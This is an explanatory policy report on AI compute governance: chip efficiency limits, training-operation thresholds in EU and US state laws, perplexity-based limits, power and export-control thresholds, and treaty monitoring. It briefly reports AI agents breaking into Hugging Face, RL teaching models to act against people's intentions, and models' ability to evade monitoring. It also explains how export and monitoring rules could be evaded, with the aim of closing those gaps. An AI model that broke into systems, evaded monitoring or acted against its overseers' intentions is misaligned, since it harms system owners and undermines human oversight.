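Some hardware and software gains overlap. Shorter number formats raise FLOP/J, but a model can use them only if better training methods preserve its quality, so a forecaster could easily count the same improvement twice. Gains from more exotic chips would overlap with software even more, since a probabilistic machine would need different models from the ones that run on GPUs.

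Adding chip technology and chip production together also leaves out how they interact. A chip as fast as Rubin at the FP4 efficiency ceiling would use about 7 watts instead of around 2,000. Using the same amount of electricity would then take 240 to 310 times as many chips, or chips that much faster. If the industry also had 100,000 times as much energy, it would need more than 20 million times as many chips of Rubin's speed as today. Forethought's chip production figure accounts for the energy but not for the factories needed to make enough efficient chips to use it.

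FLOP/J is therefore a good measure of the long-run limit only if energy is scarce and silicon is cheap. At present, energy is plentiful and silicon is expensive, so FLOP per dollar better describes what limits developers. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that the rated speed of chips is also a poor guide to the computation developers get, because most of that speed goes unused. Faster memory could give a developer more computation than a higher FLOP/J.

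One training run couldn't use all of this computing power either. Epoch AI estimates that communication delays limit a run to 1e32 FLOP, only 6 orders of magnitude above a recent frontier run. New networks and training methods could raise that limit, but signals take about 16 minutes to cross the Earth's orbit, so a solar-powered computer spread around the Sun couldn't work on one model the way a data center does, though it could run an immense number of separate copies.

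### Chip technology and the intelligence explosion

Forethought uses "intelligence explosion" to mean a period of very fast progress in which AI systems design better AI systems. In one version, AI improves software and chip designs while people build roughly the same number of chips as before. The CMOS ceiling seems to leave enough room for this, since a 200-fold gain in chip efficiency is worth about five years of algorithmic progress at the current rate.

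Hardware could improve 200-fold in about 2.3 years if FLOP per dollar doubled every 0.3 years, as it does in the last year of Davidson's simulations. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI researchers with no extra equipment could speed up hardware research about 100-fold. But a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so many of the improved chips would reach data centers only when this rapid improvement was nearly over, unless AI also sped up construction and manufacturing.

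Others expect progress to slow long before it reaches the ceiling. Forethought itself says that diminishing returns or regulation could cause this. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* calls fifty years of prices halving every 2.5 years too optimistic. A reader who works in the industry replied that chip factories were becoming so expensive that, if the trend continued, one would cost more than the world's economic output by around 2080. Factories depend on lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, and each generation costs more and sells in smaller numbers. The estimate is plausible, since a $20 billion factory whose cost doubles every four years would overtake a $100 trillion economy growing at 3% in about 60 years.

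Davidson's own estimate of research returns also implies a slowdown, because returns that high can't last as chips approach a fixed limit. If each doubling of cumulative research spending brought five doublings of FLOP per dollar, and energy efficiency kept pace, the industry would use up a 200-fold gain in efficiency by the time cumulative spending had nearly tripled. At 17% annual growth, roughly the rate Davidson expects spending to settle at, that would take under seven years.

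The evidence for a slowdown seems stronger for transistors than for chip design. Improving a transistor takes slow, expensive factory experiments, but an AI system can test a new circuit layout in simulation. The H100 also uses roughly ten times as many transistors per operation as its arithmetic needs. A chip-driven explosion would therefore probably begin with a roughly tenfold gain from better designs and then depend on how fast factories could adopt new devices.

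Software has no such delay, because developers can run a better algorithm on the chips they already own. A low ceiling on FLOP/J would therefore do little to rule out an intelligence explosion driven by software, although a shortage of chips for experiments could still slow one down.

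## Legal thresholds counted in operations

Four laws use the number of operations spent on training to decide which AI models need extra oversight. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 1e25 operations, and laws in California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 1e26. As chips get cheaper and more efficient, more developers can afford to exceed these thresholds. Better algorithms let developers build strong models with fewer operations, so fewer models need to exceed the thresholds. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in December 2026 that most of the models it had released that year took fewer than 1e26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

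### What each law counts

EU regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 1e25 floating-point operations (European Commission, *Article 51*). A developer can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

The three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 1e26 "integer or floating-point operations", so these laws don't cover a model trained with fewer, however capable it is.

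| Law | Line | Revenue test for the main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 1e25 floating-point operations | None | In force |
| California SB 53 | 1e26 integer or floating-point operations | Over $500 million a year | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

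The law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* that some of SB 53's duties apply to anyone who trains a frontier model, but most apply only above a revenue threshold. New York's legislature originally selected developers by their compute spending, and the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) describes the agreement to use revenue instead. Many of the duties in Illinois don't begin until 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

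The laws also differ in which operations they count. An explanatory recital in the EU's AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists pretraining (the first stage, when a model learns to predict text), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. California counts the original training and any later fine-tuning or modification, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a similar rule in Illinois. The state laws don't mention synthetic data, so if a developer uses 6e25 operations to generate data and another 6e25 to train on it, the total is 1.2e26 under the EU's method but perhaps only 6e25 under California's.

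The threshold of 1e26 operations comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required developers to report models trained with more operations than that. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that Illinois copied the threshold.

None of the four thresholds has changed so far. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary, for reasons such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", according to the text at ai-act-law.eu. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. California requires its Department of Technology to conduct a yearly review. An earlier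 version of SB 53 let the Attorney General make adjustments by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly.

### Cheaper chips and a fixed line

Better chips lower the cost of a run of 1e26 operations but don't change its operation count. If performance per dollar improves 49% a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the chip cost of such a run halves about every 1.7 years.

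SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 1e26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million at average cloud prices, according to the California State Assembly. If 1e26 operations cost exactly $100 million in 2024, the same run would cost about $45 million in 2026 and would not be covered. A developer would have to use more than about 2.2e26 operations to exceed the cost threshold. A cost test therefore raises the number of operations needed for coverage as hardware improves, whereas a fixed operation count becomes cheaper to reach.

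The power needed falls too. The table assumes a 90-day run and, for the two real chips, 40% utilization and the power draw of a whole facility.

| Hardware | Electricity for 1e26 operations | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| H100, FP16 | 77 GWh | 36 MW |
| Rubin, FP16 | 51 GWh | 24 MW |
| Rubin, FP8 | 12 GWh | 5 MW |
| CMOS ceiling, FP16, arithmetic only | 0.1 GWh | 44 kW |

The energy in the last row is about what nine American households use in a year. It excludes memory and cooling, and such a chip is decades away at best, but it shows that physical limits won't keep 1e26 operations out of reach of small organizations.

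Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models now exceed 1e26 operations, and that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Those projections may be too high, since Anthropic says outsiders have overestimated how much compute it uses. The states' revenue test also protects small developers from most of the burden. The EU has no such test, so falling costs matter more there. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 1e25 within months.

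### What counts as an operation

None of the four laws settles whether a combined multiplication and addition is one operation or two. Epoch AI and the chip makers count two, but the chip rounds only once, so a developer could defend counting one. A training run with 6e25 of these steps would exceed the states' threshold if each counts as two operations, but not if each counts as one.

Precision makes a larger difference. At rated speed, a 100-megawatt Rubin site would do 1e26 operations in about a week at FP16 and in less than a day at FP4. If a developer repeats an FP16 run in FP4, the legal count stays the same, but the run finishes almost nine times as fast. If the FP4 model needs three times as many operations to reach the same quality, its legal count triples even though it takes about a third of the machine time. Lawmakers could correct for this by weighting each operation by its number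 of bits, as U.S. chip export rules do.

A training run in 8-bit integers would not count toward the EU threshold if "floating point operations" is read literally, but it would count under the state laws.

Analog and optical machines are harder to classify because they don't store numbers as integers or in floating point. A 512-by-512 grid of resistors does the work of about half a million operations in a single step. The EU rule refers to computation "measured in" floating-point operations, which suggests that the operations serve as a unit, so a regulator could convert the grid's work into equivalent digital operations. The state laws similarly refer to a quantity of computing power, but a developer could argue that a machine without integers or floating-point numbers performs neither kind of operation. A different bill on the Illinois General Assembly website would cover analog machines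 more clearly because it uses the broader wording "computational operations, such as integer or floating-point operations".

This probably won't matter soon, because analog arrays are much better suited to running trained models than to training them. A company that trains a model on GPUs and then moves it to analog chips has used only GPUs for the operations that count toward the threshold.

A p-bit chip is the hardest case, because it draws random samples and does no digital arithmetic. Extropic's simulated image generator could have three different counts per picture:

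- 9.8 million, if each p-bit update is one operation
- about 120 million, if each of the 12 additions in an update is one
- about 2 million, if the count is what a conventional network needs for pictures of similar quality

These counts differ by a factor of 60, and even the broader Illinois wording doesn't show which to use. The last method would be the most consistent with how regulators treat GPUs, but it requires finding an equivalent conventional model. The problem isn't urgent, since Extropic's planned cluster of a billion p-bits would take about four years to do 1e26 additions.

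| Training hardware | EU AI Act | State laws | Broader Illinois wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 or FP4 chips | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| 8-bit integer chips | Not covered on a literal reading | Covered | Covered |
| Analog or optical arrays | Covered if converted | Doubtful | Covered |
| P-bit chips | Covered if converted | Doubtful | Probably covered, but the unit is unclear |

The EU is less exposed to these gaps than the table suggests, because the Commission can designate a model without counting anything.

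### The case for counting, and the case against

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made one of the most detailed cases for compute thresholds in a 2024 paper. Training compute rises with capability, developers can estimate it before a run starts, and outsiders can check it. They argued that no other measure had all three advantages. They wanted regulators to use compute only to pick out models for closer examination, and to choose safety requirements after evaluating those models.

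Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, opposed such thresholds in an essay the same year. She argued mainly that the relationship between compute and risk is very uncertain and changes quickly. Small new models often outperform much larger old ones, and nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which size. Hooker expected the thresholds then in use to fail, and recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

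Anthropic's disclosure is strong evidence for Hooker's side. On December 4, 2026, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year had used less than 1e26 operations, some considerably less. backslashN (2026) notes in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes training done after pretraining. Vladimir Nesov replies there that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

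According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish said that much of the recent improvement came from algorithms and that progress could speed up as AI does more of the algorithm research. McCandlish also said that an incident in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, was left out because of reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold.

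If algorithms improve threefold a year, a model that took 1e26 operations when Biden signed the order in 2023 would take about 4e24 now, which is below the EU's threshold. backslashN worries that such progress also undermines proposed international agreements that would let algorithmic research stay public and rely on monitoring large computing clusters.

The four laws also don't count computation spent running a model, even though a developer can get better answers by letting the model work on a problem for longer. This gap is partly offset because models learn to use the extra time well through reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage of training that rewards good answers and counts as training under the laws. But if a company later gives the same model 100 times as many tokens per problem, the model's legal count doesn't change.

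Heim and Koessler could accept most of this and still defend an operation count as a first filter. The filter can flag some harmless models, since flagged models are only examined further. Missing dangerous models is a much worse failure, and the disclosure suggests that the states' threshold now misses many of the models it was meant to catch.

### Moving the line

Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 1e25 operations since June 2026, according to IT之家. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. Lowering a threshold tenfold offsets about two years of algorithmic progress if efficiency triples each year, or one year if it grows tenfold, the central estimate in Epoch AI's newsletter.

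Lawmakers could instead index the threshold so it changes every year, but they would first have to decide what to hold constant. The table starts from 1e26 operations in December 2026 and applies the trends described earlier.

| What stays constant | Change per year | Line in December 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| The number of operations | None | 1e26 |
| The model's ability | Divide by 3 | 1.2e24 |
| The chip cost of the run | Multiply by 1.49 | 4.9e26 |
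| Size relative to the largest runs | Multiply by 5 | 6e28 |

The last three rows differ by a factor of 50,000. The EU's amendment clause names both algorithms and hardware efficiency, which are reasons to move the threshold in opposite directions. For laws about catastrophic risk, it makes the most sense to tie the threshold to a fixed level of model ability, because a model doesn't become safer when its competitors get bigger. That would bring in many more small developers over time, but a revenue test can address that separately, as it does in the states.

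To index a threshold by ability, regulators need to know how fast algorithms improve. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index*, which tracks model ability over time, can help. Epoch AI combines its scores with training compute data to estimate how much of the improvement came from more operations and how much from better software. Published estimates of algorithmic progress still vary widely, so any index would need frequent correction.

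Regulators could also test capabilities directly. The AI Act already defines high-impact models by their capabilities, and the operation count only creates a presumption that a model qualifies. But tests come later than a count, when the developer may already be using the model internally, so the two work better together.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI proposed a different measure in November 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by how well they predict text they haven't seen. The score is

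$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

where N is the number of tokens and p_i is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score means better predictions. People also call it the pretraining loss.

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. If the scores use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to more than 45%. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further transformative capabilities at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of about 50%. He wants developers to agree on limits that they won't cross until they can better understand and monitor their models.

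In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's score fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then. At the newer rate, a score takes about eight months to fall from 0.8 to 0.7.

Perplexity avoids several of the problems with counting operations. Better pretraining algorithms lower the score, so a limit based on it would reflect them. Precision doesn't matter, and the kind of chip matters only for p-bit models. These models can draw samples easily, but calculating the probability of a particular text means summing over every possible combination of the model's bits, which is impossible for a large model. Regulators would have to rely on estimates of its score.

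The scores are also hard to compare between companies. Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers the score for each token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). If two models predict a passage equally well, and one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 140, scores of 1.0 and 0.71 describe the same ability. Scoring per character would fix this, but the companies would also have to use the same test text. OpenAI used text from its own codebase, and it admits the sample was small (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

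Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own scores and welcomed shared measures, but described three drawbacks of a limit based on loss. The most important is that loss leaves out RL. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch AI index:

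| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet show the same pattern, with almost identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140. A count of operations would at least include reinforcement learning, but it would also tend to stop GPT-4.5 first because it was the larger model.

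The second drawback is that developers could cheat. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan argues that they could change their training, at almost no cost, in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. The third drawback is that limiting pretraining would push companies toward more RL, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to teach models to act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of RL training environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

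Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also worries companies waiting at a limit could use the time to find better ways to train.

Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors would check the numbers from inside the companies, because outsiders can estimate operations from a company's chips and electricity but can't estimate loss that way. OpenAI's leaders backed perplexity again on November 30, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, found that their post didn't specify a first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

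## Thresholds and monitoring based on power, energy or chip performance

Outsiders can meter a building's electricity and count the chips inside, but they can't directly measure a model's loss or count its training operations. Several laws and proposals therefore set limits in kilowatts, megawatts or chip performance. As chips improve, a site under a fixed power limit can do more computation every year, while fewer chips are enough to cross a fixed performance limit. For example, the US limit on supplying computing power to Chinese companies, in force since November 2026, equals about 760 H100s but only 86 Rubin GPUs.

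### Kilowatts and megawatts

A regulation that the European Commission adopted in 2024 requires operators of EU data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to send energy and sustainability data to a European database. They report once a year, according to the *Energy Efficiency Directive* page of the trade association EUDCA. The regulation is about sustainability, so it covers a bank's servers as well as AI clusters.

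In 2026, the European Commission proposed turning these reports into electronic labels that rate each data center, and took comments on the draft until April 23. Uptime Intelligence's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticizes the draft for ignoring the efficiency of the computing equipment. Two otherwise identical buildings could therefore get the same label even if one held H100s and the other Rubins, which do about five times as much 8-bit arithmetic per joule.

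American proposals go further and would stop construction. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders in March, would pause new AI data centers until Congress passes safeguards. The Senate text covers any site whose owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale". It also covers any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling to individual components or racks that receive at least 20 kilowatts each. The rack test separates AI hardware from ordinary servers fairly well, since a rack of Rubin chips can draw 227 kilowatts.

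The federal bill to impose a moratorium on AI data centers was unlikely to advance, according to the Associated Press' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's House version was still in committee at the end of August (LegiScan, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). By March, more than 100 communities had enacted their own moratoria and 12 states were considering them, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). New York's bill, S.9144, would pause sites above 20 megawatts for three years, according to *Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez Introduce Federal AI Data Center Moratorium Bill*.

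### Export limits on chips

US export rules measure a chip's speed and ignore its energy use. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines total processing performance, or TPP, as

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits per number)

The factor of 2 is there because each step counts as two operations. Multiplying by the number of bits means a chip doesn't score higher just for using shorter formats. For example, 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second and 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip supports several formats, BIS uses the one with the highest TPP. BIS doesn't count speed gained by skipping zeros.

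Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic in square millimeters. The control list, as printed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), covers data-center chips in these ranges:

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Stricter | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
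| Less strict | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Less strict | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

An H100 does 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is about 15,800. With 814 square millimeters of silicon, its performance density is about 19. A Rubin GPU has a TPP of 140,000, which is 29 times the stricter limit.

The density test stops a manufacturer from avoiding the rules by selling a large chip in a few pieces. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of only 3,960, but its density would still be 19, so the rules would cover it. Splitting the chip into 11 pieces would avoid the rules, since each piece would have a TPP of 1,440, which is too low for the density test to apply.

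BIS adopted these simpler measures in October 2023, after chip makers adapted their products to the first version of the rules, issued in October 2022 (Federal Register, 2023). The criteria that BIS replaced depended partly on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, and NVIDIA had responded by selling Chinese customers an H100 with slower links.

In January 2026, BIS loosened its policy on exports to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It now decides license applications for these chips case by case, instead of presuming that it will deny them. The limits are high enough to include NVIDIA's H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory. According to the Federal Register (2026), the exporter must show that shipments to China won't exceed half of the product's US sales, and an independent American laboratory must test samples.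 The memory limit matters because TPP alone is a poor predictor of how fast a chip will produce text.

### Chinese customers in foreign data centers

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could use restricted chips by renting time on them in someone else's data center. Exporters needed a license to send such chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) confirmed in May. But BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network wasn't an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

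The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed most of this gap on November 19. Exporters now need a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop displays.

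Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million TPP, summed across any data centers networked to operate as one. Data centers that already provide this much have 90 days to get a license. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the threshold in particular.

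A site at the threshold could do about 4.7e24 operations in 90 days, working in FP8 at 40% utilization. That is slightly more than the roughly 4e24 operations now needed to match a 1e26 run from 2023, given threefold annual gains in algorithmic efficiency. The threshold is therefore low enough to cover sites that could train a strong model.

The threshold is also getting low in physical terms. A site at the threshold would draw about 1.1 megawatts with H100s but only about 215 kilowatts with Rubins, and the Rubins would fill little more than one rack. An earlier rule, which BIS never enforced and has now rescinded, would have let each buyer import 26.9 million TPP a year under a license exception, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. That allowance equaled 1,700 H100s when BIS wrote the rule in January 2025 and would equal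 192 Rubins today.

### The energy for 1e26 operations

A limit in watts corresponds to a number of operations only if the hardware and number format are known. At the H100's peak of 1.4e12 FLOP/J, 1e26 operations take 7.1e13 joules, or 20 gigawatt-hours. Spread over 90 days (7.8 million seconds), that is an average of 9 megawatts. The same calculation for other hardware gives:

| Hardware | Format | What the figure includes | Energy | Average power |
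|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | FP16 | Chip | 20 GWh | 9 MW |
| Rubin | FP4 | Whole site | 2 GWh | 0.9 MW |
| CMOS ceiling | FP16 | Arithmetic only | about 100 MWh | 44 kW |
| Landauer's limit | 8-bit | Erasing bits | about 1 kWh | 0.4 W |

These rows aren't directly comparable, because the formats and system boundaries differ. Nearly all of the drop from 9 to 0.9 megawatts comes from the shorter format, since a Rubin site working in FP16 would need 8 megawatts. The last row assumes that each operation erases about 10 bits. Ordinary logic gates erase up to 240 bits per operation, which would raise the energy to about 19 kilowatt-hours.

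Real training runs need several times more power than these peak figures. At typical utilization, the same run would draw about 36 megawatts on H100s and 5 to 24 megawatts on Rubins, which developers would probably run in FP8 or FP16 instead of FP4.

### A fixed power limit over time

If chips keep getting 40% more efficient each year, a site with a fixed power limit will be able to do 29 times as many operations a day after ten years. A 20-megawatt site could also do four times as many operations by running for a year instead of 90 days, so a limit on total energy would be harder to get around than a limit on power.

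Better algorithms weaken the limit faster. If they improve threefold a year, the two trends together cut the power needed to train a model of a given ability about 4.2-fold a year. The table follows a model that takes 20 megawatts for 90 days in 2026:

| Year | Power needed, better chips only | Better chips and algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20 MW | 20 MW |
| 2028 | 10 MW | 1.1 MW |
| 2030 | 5.2 MW | 64 kW |

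The last column depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is very uncertain. But even at half the assumed rate, a model that needs a large, conspicuous building today would need only an ordinary one within several years.

The largest training runs keep using more power despite efficiency gains, because developers use those gains to train bigger models. A government would almost certainly notice a gigawatt data center under construction.

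Monitoring large sites could therefore work well for finding out who is training the most advanced models, but poorly for preventing others from reproducing them later. If the power needed to train a given model falls 4.2-fold a year, a model that takes 100 megawatts today would need only 1 megawatt in a little over three years. Governments would have about three years to prepare before sites too small to stand out could match the model's abilities, and less if its weights leaked.

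### Treaty limits and remote detection

Some treaty proposals set much lower limits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt progress toward superintelligence, published a draft agreement in November 2025. The agreement would ban training runs above 1e24 operations and require monitoring of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would take two years at peak FP16 speed to do 1e24 operations, so unmonitored clusters couldn't quickly reach that limit.

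But these limits involve very little power. Sixteen H100s draw about 23 kilowatts including cooling, while two Rubins have a slightly higher TPP and draw about 5 kilowatts. A banned run of 1e24 operations would need about 360 kilowatts for 90 days on H100s and about 55 kilowatts on Rubins in FP8. Both are below the EU's reporting threshold.

In a 2024 paper, Akash Wasil and colleagues reviewed ten ways of verifying compliance with an AI agreement. Remote sensing and energy monitoring can be done without the cooperation of the country being watched, while inspections of data centers and chip factories, and chips that report their own location or use, require its cooperation.

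Satellites can spot large sites during construction, but detecting data centers by their heat is harder. Nearly all of a data center's electricity ends up as heat. A gigawatt site gives off as much heat as the noon sun delivers to a square kilometer, and a 1-megawatt site as much as it delivers to 1,000 square meters, roughly the area of a supermarket roof. Each pixel in Landsat's thermal images covers ten times that area. Sharper commercial images taken at night would show more, but cooling towers carry away much of the heat as water vapor, which warms the roof very little.

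An electricity meter can also give clues about what a site is doing. During training, thousands of chips compute and pause in step, and Meta reported power swings of tens of megawatts while training Llama 3. Serving many users produces a smoother load. But an operator can hide the swings, and newer server racks store energy to even them out because the swings strain the grid.

A treaty with limits as low as 16 H100s therefore can't rely on power, heat or satellite images to find violations, and would have to track the chips.

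### New kinds of chips

A working reversible chip would cause problems for both kinds of rule. It would reduce the electricity and heat that monitors look for, and because it saves the most energy when it runs slowly, it could fall below the export limits. A reversible chip as large as an H100 that ran at a tenth of the speed would have a TPP of about 1,580, just under the 1,600 at which the lowest controls start. A buyer could match an H100 with ten of these chips, without a license. They wouldn't count under the November rule either, because it applies only to chips on the control list.

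Probabilistic chips fit the rules even less well. The control list covers chips with "digital processing units" and measures them by multiplications and additions, but Extropic's Z1 adds analog currents to decide how each p-bit flips. BIS could count each connection as one multiply-and-add step, since the circuit multiplies a weight by +1 or −1 and adds the result. Z1 would then do about 216 trillion steps a second, and its TPP would be about 430 with 1-bit weights or 3,450 with 8-bit weights, both below the 4,800 threshold. The planned cluster of a billion p-bits would total 1.6 million TPP with 1-bit weights or 12.8 million with 8-bit weights, and only the second exceeds the limit for data centers.

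It is less clear whether the list covers analog chips. It gives "in-memory processors" as an example of what it covers, and the IBM chips have digital inputs and outputs. But a manufacturer could still argue that an array of resistors isn't a digital processing unit.

BIS's definition of performance density counts only the area of logic with non-planar transistors, in which the gate wraps around a raised channel. Foundries adopted these at around 16 nanometers, and most older processes make flat transistors. A chip made entirely with flat transistors has no such area, so the formula divides by zero. The most natural reading is that the density test doesn't apply to it, which leaves only the 4,800 limit. BIS also requires foundries to presume that certain large chips are controlled, but only if the process is at 16 nanometers or below or the transistors are non-planar.

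This gap is small for conventional chips, because old processes are too inefficient to compete. But Extropic and Vaire both built their test chips on older processes, which many more factories can run, including a large number in China. If such chips could train strong models, limiting access to the most advanced factories would no longer limit AI. Nobody has shown that they can, so BIS has time to fix the definition. Removing the word "digital" and counting all logic area would close part of the gap with little burden on the makers of ordinary chips.

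### Indexing, counting and combining

Lowering a fixed limit every year to keep up with progress would work for only a few years. A limit of 12 million TPP, divided by three each year to match better algorithms, would fall to 148,000 by 2030, about the TPP of one Rubin GPU. Lowering a 20-megawatt limit to match both chips and algorithms would take it to 64 kilowatts, which many ordinary server rooms exceed. Export rules, by contrast, are meant to keep a lead over China, which is a reason to raise their limits as American chips improve, as BIS did in January.

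Registering chips at the factory would cover them wherever they went, including small sites that draw little power. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and three companies make nearly all of the fast memory used with them. A register would also suit slow reversible chips better than power monitoring does, because a buyer would need more of them to do the same work.

Parts of a monitoring system already exist. Foundries have to estimate how many transistors a chip has by multiplying its area by the density of the process, and they must presume that a chip with 30 billion or more is controlled unless its designer has approved status and attests otherwise. An H100 has 80 billion. The January rule requires exporters to state how many units they have sold in the United States and to list remote users in China and several other countries. These requirements don't create a register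 of who holds which chip, and they don't cover the millions of chips already sold. Those chips would take years to wear out, and enforcing a treaty that started with a limit of 16 H100s would require finding them.

Power data would be most useful for checking such a register. If an owner declared 10,000 Rubins, the site should draw about 25 megawatts, and a reading of 50 would suggest hidden hardware. The check couldn't catch small discrepancies, because the power settings alone change a Rubin's draw by more than a quarter.
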